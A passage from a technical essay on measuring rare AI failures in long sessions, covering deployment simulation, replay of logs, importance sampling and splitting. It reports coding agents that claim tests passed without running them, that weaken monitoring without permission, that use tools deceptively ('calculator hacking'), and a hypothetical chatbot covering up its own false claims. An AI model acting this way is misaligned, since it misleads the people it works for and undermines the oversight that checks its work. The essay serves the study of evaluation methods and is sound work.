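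Data cleaning can remove long sessions too. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) examined 87,957 conversations that people had shared online, some with more than 700 messages. It left 8,412 conversations out of its charts as outliers, using a standard rule for unusually high or low values. That is reasonable for a chart, but in a study of rare long sessions the same rule would remove most of the relevant data.

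Some long records aren't really long sessions. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) found unrelated topics joined in single rows of a database that includes WildChat conversations. A newer WildChat release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its later traffic and used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of the activity that wasn't real conversation.

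A complete transcript may also differ from the input the model received. When a Copilot session nears the model's limit on input length, the agent drops or summarizes older messages, a process known as context compaction. Liu and colleagues found compaction in 7.8% of sessions, and it removed over 70% of the input. To replay a turn after compaction, an evaluator needs the shortened input.

### A random session is not a random turn

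Suppose a log contains 99 sessions of 5 turns each and one session of 500 turns. A randomly chosen session has a 1% chance of being the long one. But the long session contains 500 of the 995 turns, so a randomly chosen turn has about a 50% chance of coming from it. This is called length-biased sampling.

Write v(L) for the share of turns that come from sessions of length L, and m for the mean session length, which is 9.95 turns here. Then

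v(L) = L × w(L) ÷ m.

Dividing each v(L) by L and rescaling the results to add up to 1 converts shares of turns back into shares of sessions. In the example, 0.4975 ÷ 5 is 0.0995 and 0.5025 ÷ 500 is about 0.001, so after rescaling, the long session is again 1% of all sessions.

The Copilot data show how large the effect can be. The 7.8% of sessions that included compaction made 37% of the model calls and used 44% of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes). That works out to about 193 calls per session, compared with 28 for the others. Anthropic notes the same bias in its API study, which sampled individual tool calls and so over-represented agents that make many of them. This bias can't be corrected without session records.

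Failure rates need one more quantity. If q is the per-turn rate and c is the average number of failing turns in a session that has at least one, then the per-session rate is

p = m × q ÷ c.

Multiplying the mean session length in turns, m, by the per-turn failure rate, q, gives the average number of failing turns per session. Dividing that by c, the average number of failing turns in a failing session, gives the per-session failure rate. If sessions average ten turns and 35 in 100,000 turns fail, the per-session rate is 350 in 100,000 when each failing session contains one failing turn, but only 35 in 100,000 when each contains ten.

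With logs of a released model, an evaluator does not need to know c. The evaluator picks turns at random, a judge reads the whole session containing each turn and labels it as a failure or not, and the evaluator gives that session a weight of 1/L. Suppose that in a large log, 10% of the 500-turn sessions and 0.1% of the 5-turn sessions fail. Among 1,000 random turns, about 51 would belong to failing sessions, an unweighted rate of 5.1%. Weighting reduces this to 0.2%, the correct per-session rate. The result is noisy because each failing short session in the sample adds 0.2 percentage points. Sampling sessions separately within each length band is usually simpler.

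### Some failures are common enough to count

Reading the logs may be enough to estimate how often fairly common failures occur. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers at Transluce had a model judge 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from SWE-chat and their own traffic. They found severe overselling, such as reporting that tests had passed when the agent never ran them, in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, and serious weakening of monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%.

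These per-session rates come from real use and are more than a thousand times the rate in the running example. But they describe models that people were already using. The Transluce team also warns against using this data to compare models, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI developed a method called Deployment Simulation to forecast a model's failure rates before its release. Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

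1. They draw user messages at random from recent traffic with an existing model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setup meant to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet.
4. A judge labels each reply for every category of misbehavior. The share of failing replies becomes the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
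5. After release, they apply the same judge to real traffic with the new model and compare the results.

The main test forecast GPT-5.4's behavior using prefixes from GPT-5.2 conversations. The researchers registered a first forecast before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second and final forecast on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Including retrospective tests on earlier models, the study used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 categories.

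### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 combinations of model and category. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which for an actual rate of 10 in 100,000 means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

I would not read too much into the correlation. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will correlate well with the observed rates. The simplest such forecast is that the new model will have the same failure rates as the previous one. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for this baseline.

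The planned statistical test didn't show an advantage for the simulation either. It scored each forecast by how probable the observed counts would have been if the forecast were right. The simulation beat the previous-rate baseline in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the larger successes and misses.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
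| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the baseline could not do by construction. For fabricated facts it predicted a large fall, and the rate rose. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than the baseline in eight. Among the other nine, it came closer in three. Large changes are the ones that matter most for a release decision, so this is a real advantage, but an evaluator can't know beforehand which categories will change. (The simulation also did better than forecasts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult cases from real traffic.)

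The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It was 21 times as common as forecast. Chance can't explain an error this large, because 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the actual rate but only three or four at the forecast rate. Calculator hacking is also the method's best success at finding a new kind of misbehavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and in a retrospective test the automated audit would have detected it before that model's release.

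### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic, after its release. Write F for the original forecast, S for the rate in this second replay and R for the actual rate. Then

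F ÷ R = (S ÷ R) × (F ÷ S).

The first factor is the environment error. The model and the source of the prefixes are the same as in real use, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulated setup. The second factor is the prefix error, since only the source of the prefixes changes.

The environment caused most of the large errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind the real product.

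They also found that rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. This suggests using the most recent prefixes, although system prompts also changed during those weeks, which makes the comparison less clear.

### Replaying an agent's tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay. A new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and the log will have no result for it. Running the command on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, and the files or websites involved may have changed since the original session.

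Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tool results. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the time of that session, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The model could run commands in the copy of the code. They tested this method on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees.

To check realism, OpenAI showed a model the real and simulated continuations of the same session and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. With a perfect simulation, this rate would be 50%. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 on that model's own Codex sessions and reported that the misbehavior rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars."

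This version of the method comes closest to long agent sessions, because a Codex continuation can include many tool calls and the new model has to build on its own earlier actions for a while. But the simulator relies partly on the original session, which the researchers say helps less when the new model takes a very different path. The two paths will probably diverge over hundreds of tool calls, so I expect the simulation to become less realistic in the long sessions that matter here.

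### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could replace those logs. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each.

The resulting rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates are surprisingly accurate for conversations two or three years out of date, and probably accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one.

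It is much less useful for long sessions. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two or fewer user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting. In the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses probably explain much of that figure, because the average error across all the misalignment categories was only 3.6-fold. But the errors could be even larger for a coding agent, because the real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex.

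The two kinds of replay also weight sessions differently. Sheahan and Carroll gave every conversation the same weight, while sampling turns at random from OpenAI's own traffic gives more weight to long conversations. This difference, rather than the age of the data, may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results.

### What replay can miss in a long session

The most basic limit is sample size. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The running example's per-turn rate of about 1.4 in a million is well below that limit. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 random turns would contain no failures about three times out of four.

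Replay also only slightly reduces the number of replies needed for an accurate estimate. Getting 100 failures from random turns would take about 72 million replies, nearly as many as the 80 million turns in ten million complete sessions. As with whole sessions, drawing only from long sessions would cut this to about 30 million. If failures happened mainly after, say, turn 250, replay would reduce the number of replies far more, because the evaluator could start there.

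Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

The other main problem, which a larger sample wouldn't solve, is that the new model writes only the next reply in each replayed conversation. All the earlier replies come from the old model, so the new model never continues a conversation that contains its own mistakes. Suppose a new chatbot makes a small false claim in 2% of turns, and only after the first such claim does each later turn have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious attempt to cover it up. If the old model never made false claims, replay would show no cover-ups at any turn, however many prefixes the evaluator used. In real use, about 2.5% of 300-turn sessions would contain a cover-up, compared with about 1 in 50,000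 five-turn sessions.

Replaying conversations can also overestimate how often a model misbehaves. In DelusionEval, the histories contained many bad replies by GPT-4o, and a newer model might have behaved better after a history of its own replies.

The prefix error that Williams and colleagues measured never exceeded about 2.5-fold, which is some evidence that using another model's conversation histories distorts the estimates little. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models, and the published rates average over early and late turns. If late turns were 5% of the sample and their true failure rate were five times the replayed one, the overall rate would be only 1.2 times the forecast. Nobody would notice this difference, because it is smaller than the method's median error.

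Williams and colleagues write that in preliminary experiments they "did not find meaningful improvements" from simulating several turns instead of a single reply. This suggests that one reply is mostly enough for estimating average rates in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, but I don't think we can infer much from it about sessions of 300 turns. The researchers don't report how many turns they simulated or how large the differences were. Errors in the simulated setup were also large enough to hide a modest gain, and simulated user messages may have added more. OpenAI says that simulating more than one reply may be important for making the method more realistic.

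A developer could learn more from data it already has. Williams and colleagues compared a new model's replies on its own prefixes with its replies on the previous model's prefixes. After releasing a model, a developer could make the same comparison using only turns past the hundredth. A large difference would mean that the new model's own history affects its replies in long sessions. But for failures as rare as those in the running example, this comparison would need tens of millions of replies.

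## How does importance sampling work, and what goes wrong as sessions grow longer?

With plain sampling and replay, the evaluator waits for failures to occur at their natural frequency. With importance sampling, the evaluator instead draws samples from a proposal distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a weight below one to correct for the higher frequency.

### The estimator

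Write P(x) for the probability of a sample x under the reference distribution, Q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and h(x) for the judge's label, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate p is the sum of P(x) × h(x) over all possible samples. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ P(x) × h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) ÷ Q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal Q, so the evaluator can estimate it by drawing n samples from Q, multiplying each label by the importance weight w(x) = P(x) ÷ Q(x), and taking the mean. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p, as long as Q gives some probability to every failure that can happen under P.

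In the running example, 1% of sessions are long and 1 in 1,000 of these fails, while one in a million short sessions fails. Suppose the proposal draws long and short sessions equally often. A long session then has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and a short one has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. On average, 100,000 sessions would contain 50 long failures and 0.05 short ones, so the estimate averages

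(50 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.98) ÷ 100,000 = 0.00001099,

which is the true rate.

An average of 0.05 short failures per test means that about 19 tests in 20 would contain none, and their estimates would be around 1.0 per 100,000. When a test does contain one, that failure counts as much as 99 long failures and raises the estimate to about 3.0. The relative error is 42%, compared with 95% for plain sampling with the same number of sessions.

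This proposal needs about a fifth as many sessions as plain sampling for the same accuracy, but nearly four times as many turns, because half of its sessions have 300 turns. Measuring only the long sessions takes less work but leaves the short ones unmeasured. A large reduction in turns requires a proposal that makes failures more common within sessions of a given length, not one that only changes the mix of sessions.

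### Good proposals and misleading ones

The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Its formula is Q(x) = P(x) × h(x) ÷ p, so every weight equals p and a single sample gives the exact answer. Building it requires already knowing p, but it shows what to aim for.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error of the estimate into two parts:

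(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of proposal samples that fail. D (a chi-square divergence) measures how much the mix of failures in those samples differs from the mix in real use, and it is zero if the proposal makes every kind of failure more common by the same factor. With r = 0.5 and D = 0, a thousand samples give an error of about 3%, however rare the failures are in real use.

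Importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate when the proposal leaves out a way the model can fail. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 5 in a million, and the evaluator knows about only one of them. The proposal runs the original model half the time and otherwise runs a version that always fails in the known way. A test of 1,000 samples would contain about 500 failures, each with a weight of about 1/100,000. The estimate would be about 5 in a million, with an apparent standard error of about 3%, although the true rate is 10 in a million.

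The unknown kind of failure would appear in about one in 400 such tests. Its weight is 2, so the estimate would jump to 2,000 in a million, 200 times the true rate. The average over all tests is still correct, but an evaluator who runs only one test will almost certainly get half the true rate, with a narrow error bar.

Running the original model for part of the sample is a precaution called defensive sampling. If a share α of the samples comes from the original model, no weight can exceed 1/α, and the test needs at most about 1/α times as many samples as plain sampling. In the example, these samples would eventually reveal the unknown failure, though no faster than plain sampling would. Without them, the estimate would be too low in every test, however large the sample.

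### Effective sample size

Uneven weights waste samples. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w².

If 100 samples all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 of them have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 3.9, because that one sample largely determines the average.

Evaluators can compute the effective sample size for all samples or only for the failures. A low value is a clear warning, but the estimate can still be badly wrong when the value is high. In the example with two kinds of failure, the 500 observed failures have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 500, the maximum possible. Yang and colleagues warn that missed failures can make D arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high. It is also useful to check that the average weight over all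 samples, including the safe ones, is close to 1, although the misleading proposal passes this check too.

### Changing the inputs

Whether a model fails depends on what people ask and on the random sampling of the model's output, and an evaluator can change the distribution of either. An evaluator who reweights inputs has to know how probable each one is in real use, but can treat the model as a black box. Reweighting outputs requires the model's probability for every token it writes, which outsiders usually can't get for a closed model.

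Early work on language models changed the inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, first released in 2024, Wu and Hilton (2025) used tiny models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were strings of about 20 to 35 tokens, most of them drawn independently from simple distributions such as common English words. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next.

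The researchers chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and established the true values with about 4.3 billion samples per distribution. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost never produce the target token. Two forms of importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, and then plain sampling. One form of importance sampling adjusted the probabilities at each position of the input separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs.

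The position-by-position method worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because tokens interact more in larger models. Importance sampling can measure only failures that appear in samples from the proposal. Wu and Hilton describe how it would fail entirely on a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input, because finding an input that gives a chosen hash is practically impossible, even though the probability of that hash is easy to work out.

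These experiments are a long way from sessions. The behavior is one token long, and real messages are not strings of independent words.

### The cross-entropy method

Most evaluators don't know in advance which inputs cause failures, but they can use the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal from the failures they find. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, using about 100,000 versions of each. The procedure has four steps.

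1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, which at first treats all values as equally likely.
2. Keep the inputs on which the model fails, with their importance weights.
3. For each name or number, compute its weighted share of these failures, and move the proposal part of the way toward that share.
4. After ten rounds, mix in some of the original distribution as a precaution and make the final estimate.

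The method works when failures cluster, as they often did in these problems. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, but about nine in ten of the published savings were below tenfold. There was almost no saving on a problem that the same model got wrong 2.6% of the time, with failures spread widely. The estimates were still precise enough to separate models that a normal benchmark would rate as equal. For example, gpt-oss-20b failed one problem 0.025% of the time, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed it 0.061% of the time.

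The record 156-fold saving also depended on how the researchers defined a failure. They took a majority vote over several answers to each input, and used 16 votes to get that saving. With eight votes, the saving on the same problem was 2.75-fold, and with four there was almost none.

The cross-entropy method samples each input in proportion to its share of the failures. This is ideal if every input either always fails or never fails, and voting pushes inputs toward those extremes. If all inputs fail only occasionally, it is best to sample each one in proportion to its real-world probability times the square root of its failure rate.

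In the running example, with session length as the only variable, the cross-entropy rule would make 91% of the sampled sessions long, and the estimate would be no more accurate than plain sampling with the same number of sessions. The square-root rule would make 24% of them long and would need about a sixth as many sessions as plain sampling for the same accuracy.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to other features of a session, such as its topic or the tools an agent can use, and use logs to find what share of real sessions has each feature. This would extend the work of Kim and colleagues, who tested only single problems. It would also need the square-root correction, because misbehavior in a long session is rarely certain.

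### Changing the outputs

Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and change the model instead. They sample answers from a proposal model, a version of the original that is more likely to give a harmful answer. Each answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal model.

Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. The researchers can mix the two versions' probabilities at each token, and they can let the original model finish the answer after a set number of tokens. They choose the settings with a form of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests, and then use a single proposal for all the requests.

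On their set of harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 plain ones. They report that 500 weighted samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they tested with 20 leading questions each. It saved more samples for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

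The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. If the true probability of failure is 1 in 10,000, a plain sample of 10,000 contains one failure on average, and the researchers left out requests whose plain sample contained no failures. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and there is no independent count to check those against.

They also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harm. For one request, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully was 1.4 in 10 million for the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 for the worst rephrasing. Plain sampling showed the same pattern. With 100 answers per request, 11% of a set of original requests produced at least one harmful answer, compared with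 61% of their worst rephrasings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a population of users will get harmful answers, so Angell and colleagues add a forecast for unseen queries.

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events with a method called Iterative Unalignment. It also samples from an altered version of the model, and limits how far that version departs from the original by monitoring the effective sample size. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, both small models by current standards.

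Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen token in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Events this simple let the researchers work out the right answer. At every step of an ordinary run, they could see the probability that the model would pick the token next, whether or not it did. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over runs, gives an accurate reference value even for an event with a 1 in a billion chance.

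For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million in 50-token outputs, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Importance sampling used about 1/950 as much compute, including the compute for training the proposal.

The savings were smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, with a probability of about 4 in a million, the method reduced compute by a factor of 11. It was wasteful for common events, because the training meant that measuring an event with a probability of about 1 in 400 took roughly 59 times as much compute as plain sampling.

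These events also suit the method unusually well because the model's own probability for the token shows whether the proposal is improving, even before the token appears. There is no such number for deceiving a user. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest training on a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. This signal can also cover some safe runs with little harm. But if it leaves out one route to the failure, the proposal may miss that route too, which would make the estimate too low.

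### How close do proposals get to real failures?

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison so far. They generated 50 million responses to each of 20 real user prompts with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and searched the billion responses for seven behaviors, such as swearing or switching to Chinese characters. From these they built 21 tasks in which the behavior has a known probability, between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. A good proposal has to produce the behavior in at least 10% of its responses, and those examples have to resemble the real ones.

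No method was both faithful and light on compute. Methods that needed little compute, such as adding an instruction to the prompt, stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences (runs of the model on one response). The simplest compute-heavy method, collecting real examples by plain sampling and training the model on them, caught up after about a million inferences and kept improving. But importance sampling is supposed to avoid the work of finding those examples. More elaborate training methods from earlier papers were no better.

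Xun and colleagues also used the proposals to estimate the probability of each behavior, with 960 samples each. The best of the methods that used little compute were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Training on real examples with the most compute, about four million inferences, gave the lowest error, which was still a factor of three to four. Plain sampling would have done better with the same number of inferences, because four million ordinary responses would contain about 40 examples of even the rarest behavior, for an error of about 16%.

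Their analysis shows why most of the errors were underestimates. The number of samples needed is roughly e^K ÷ r, where r is again the share of samples that show the behavior. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the proposal's examples are from the real ones. If r = 0.25, about 80 samples are enough when K = 3, but about 90,000 are needed when K = 10, the average after training on real examples with half a million inferences. An evaluator who draws fewer will probably miss the examples with the largest weights and so get an estimate that is too low. The proposals that needed fewer than 960 samples had a median error of about 7%, while most of the others gave underestimates.

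These results are hard to reconcile with the savings Angell and colleagues found, but the choice of behavior explains part of the difference. An adapted version of their proposals produced the behavior often enough on 12 of the 21 tasks and never on the other nine. *PosteriorBench* did not include Iterative Unalignment, and it gave every method only a yes-or-no label for each response. I think that is closer to the situation of someone measuring misbehavior, where the transcript may contain no sign of a failure until it happens.

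### The weight of a whole session

All these experiments sampled single responses, most of them very short. When Xun and colleagues tried two more complicated behaviors, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens, every method did worse, although neither behavior was especially rare. One reason they give is that the divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. In a session, it would also add up over turns.

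Suppose the proposal changes only the model, and write x_t for the model's reply at turn t. The weight of a session of T turns is a product:

w = w_1 × w_2 × … × w_T, where w_t = P(x_t given the prefix) ÷ Q(x_t given the prefix).

The logarithm of the weight is therefore a sum, and its variance grows with every turn. If the log-weights of the turns are independent and normally distributed with variance s², the log-weight of the whole session has variance T × s². A weight always averages 1 under the proposal. For a log-normal weight with an average of 1, the average of w² is e^(T × s²). The effective sample size, as a share of the sample, is the square of the average weight divided by the average of w²:

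ESS ÷ n = e^(−T × s²).

For example, if s² = 0.1, a typical reply is about a third more or less likely under one version than under the other.

| Turns | Effective share of the sample | Sessions needed to match 100 equally weighted ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 110 |
| 10 | 37% | 270 |
| 30 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 2.2 million |
| 300 | 1 part in 11 trillion | 1 quadrillion |

A proposal that works well for ten turns is useless for 300, even when it differs only slightly from the original model. If a reply has 200 tokens, a variance of 0.1 per turn allows the two to differ by only about 2% in the probability of a typical token.

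The estimate can still look plausible after this collapse. In 300-turn sessions with these weights, the 0.1% of sessions with the largest weights have 99% of the total weight. If failing sessions have the same spread of weights, a test of 1,000 sessions will usually miss most of that weight and give a rate that is far too low. The average weight is a useful check here because it would usually be far below 1.

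The problem is worse for models that reason before they answer, because the weight has to include the probability of every token in the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer. Angell and colleagues describe this case as an extension but did not test it.

Still, this collapse is not inevitable. The ideal proposal gives all failing sessions equal weights at any length, because it changes the model's behavior only in ways that matter for the failure. The calculation describes a proposal that also changes the behavior slightly at every turn in ways that don't matter. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, longer outputs did not ruin the estimates. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the required sample grew from about 350 for ten tokens to 1,100 for fifty. But fifty tokens is two or three sentences, and a session of 300 turns can easily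 have a thousand times as many.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to alter only a few turns, because the factor w_t is exactly 1 wherever the evaluator runs the original model. A 300-turn session with ten altered turns again has an effective share of 37%, instead of practically zero.

Knowing which ten turns to alter is difficult. An evaluator without a good guess could divide the session into 30 blocks of ten turns and alter one at random. The proposal is then a mixture of 30 proposals, and the evaluator has to calculate the weight from the average of their probabilities. This limits how extreme the weights become but weakens the effect of the alteration. If altering the right block makes a failure 1,000 times as likely, altering a random block makes it only about 33 times as likely.

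A special case is to alter only the first turns and then return to the original model. This seems to help within single responses. Xun and colleagues mixed each proposal with the original model for the first few tokens, then let the original model finish. The change brought the average proposal closer to the real failures for every method they combined it with. For sessions, the natural version would start from a logged prefix, alter the next few turns, and then let the original model continue. That would suit failures that grow out of one early mistake.

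Defensive sampling can also produce huge weights in long sessions. Angell and colleagues mix the two versions at every token, which limits each token's factor to 1/α, but when α is one half, the product of 100 such factors can still reach 2^100. With the same α, choosing one version at random for the whole session keeps the weight below 2 at any length. The resulting estimate can't be much worse than one from plain sampling, but it may not be any better.

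A third remedy is to weight turn by turn. Whether a session has failed by turn 10 doesn't depend on anything after turn 10, so a failure there can be weighted by only the first ten factors. Dropping the later factors leaves the estimate unbiased because each has an average of 1. This helps with early failures in long sessions, but a first failure at turn 250 still requires 250 factors.

To avoid that, the evaluator can estimate the hazard at each turn separately. The original model runs the session. At turn t, the altered model writes an extra reply to the same prefix, the judge labels it, and the evaluator then discards it and continues with the original model's reply. The hazard is the average of

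w_t × (label of the extra reply)

over sessions that have not failed before turn t. The weight has only one factor, however late the turn, and the hazards combine into a per-session rate in the same way as in a survival curve. Unlike replay with an older model's logs, this method uses prefixes that contain the new model's own earlier mistakes.

If the altered model failed in a tenth of its extra replies, with equal weights, about 900 extra replies would measure the average hazard to within 10%. Plain sampling of long sessions takes about 30 million turns for the same accuracy. The figure of 900 assumes that every prefix is equally dangerous. If only 1% of prefixes could lead to a failure, the estimate would take about 100,000 extra replies, and if dangerous prefixes were as rare as the failures themselves, the method would be barely more efficient than plain sampling. Splitting and sequential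 Monte Carlo, which copy partial sessions that seem more likely to lead to a failure, are meant for that case.

The arithmetic here is standard, but none of the five studies tested any of these remedies on sessions with more than one turn.

### Adding the user

So far the user has been missing from the formulas. Write c_1 for the user's first message and c_2, c_3 and so on for the later ones. The probability of a whole session in real use is

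P(c_1) × P(x_1 given c_1) × U(c_2 given c_1, x_1) × P(x_2 given c_1, x_1, c_2) × …,

where U is the probability that a user sends a particular message after everything that came before. Under the proposal, the formula is the same except that Q replaces P for the model's replies. When the evaluator divides one by the other, all the user terms cancel. What remains is the multi-turn estimator that Angell and colleagues propose:

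p = average of [w_1 × w_2 × … × w_T × h(session)].

They draw the first message from data, the replies from the altered model, and the later user messages from a user simulator.

Because U cancels out of the weights, the evaluator doesn't have to calculate it. The evaluator still has to draw user messages from U, though, so the method needs a probability model of the user, and the result is the failure rate with simulated users. If those simulated users give up too early or never get angry, the estimate will be wrong, and the weights won't correct it because they cover only the model's replies.

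Importance sampling also makes people's reactions harder to simulate, because the altered model often writes replies that the original almost never would. The simulator has to predict how a person would react to these replies, but logs contain few examples of such reactions.

If an evaluator also makes difficult users more common, the user terms no longer cancel. Each user message adds a factor of U divided by the message's probability under the proposal, so the evaluator needs the probability that a real person would write it. That probability can't be read from a log of real conversations. If a language model plays the user, the evaluator can compute the probability that the model would write the message. These extra factors also make the weights more uneven.

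Agent sessions partly avoid this problem because most of their turns are tool results, not user messages. If the evaluator runs the agent's commands in an isolated copy of the software, the copy produces those results, and no one has to model a person between user messages. The weight still gains a factor with every call in which the altered model acts, so the weights can collapse over a long run even if the user sends no more messages.

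## How do splitting methods reach rare sessions?

In splitting, the evaluator copies the sessions that have moved closer to failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights of those that remain. The original model writes every reply, so the weights don't collapse just because a session is long.

Researchers have so far tried splitting on single responses, single prompts and recorded dialogues. Branching a whole session is an extension of their work.

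### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

Kahn and Harris introduced splitting in 1951, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). The idea is to write a small probability as a product of larger ones. Choose six levels on the way to a failure, with the failure itself as level 6. If a trajectory (one run of a process, such as a response or a session) has to pass through the levels in order, then

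P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(level 6 given level 5).

Suppose the failure has a probability of one in a million, and one trajectory in ten gets from each level to the next. The evaluator starts 1,000 trajectories, and about 100 reach level 1. The evaluator replaces each of those with ten copies, making 1,000 again, and about 100 of these reach level 2. After six rounds, the evaluator multiplies the six observed fractions to estimate the probability of failure.

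Each fraction has a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the rounds are independent, the six squared errors add up to about 0.054, so the relative error of the overall estimate is about 23%. Plain sampling would need roughly 18 million trajectories to match that, while splitting uses 6,000, most of which cover only part of a session.

The number of levels affects the error less than one might expect. With 6,000 trajectories in total, the error is 22% with nine levels, each reached by about one in five trajectories from the level before, and 39% with three levels, each reached by one in a hundred.

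Evaluators rarely know in advance where to put the levels. Since the 2000s, researchers have also set them during the run, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015). After each round, the evaluator ranks the trajectories by a progress score and puts the next level at the score the top tenth reached. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014), Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset studied a version that replaces the k lowest-scoring trajectories at every step. They proved the estimate is unbiased for any k, provided each replacement is an exact, fresh draw from the trajectories above the level.

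### Copies that share an ancestor

In practice, a replacement is usually a copy, and copies of the same trajectory share its past. This makes the real error larger than 23%.

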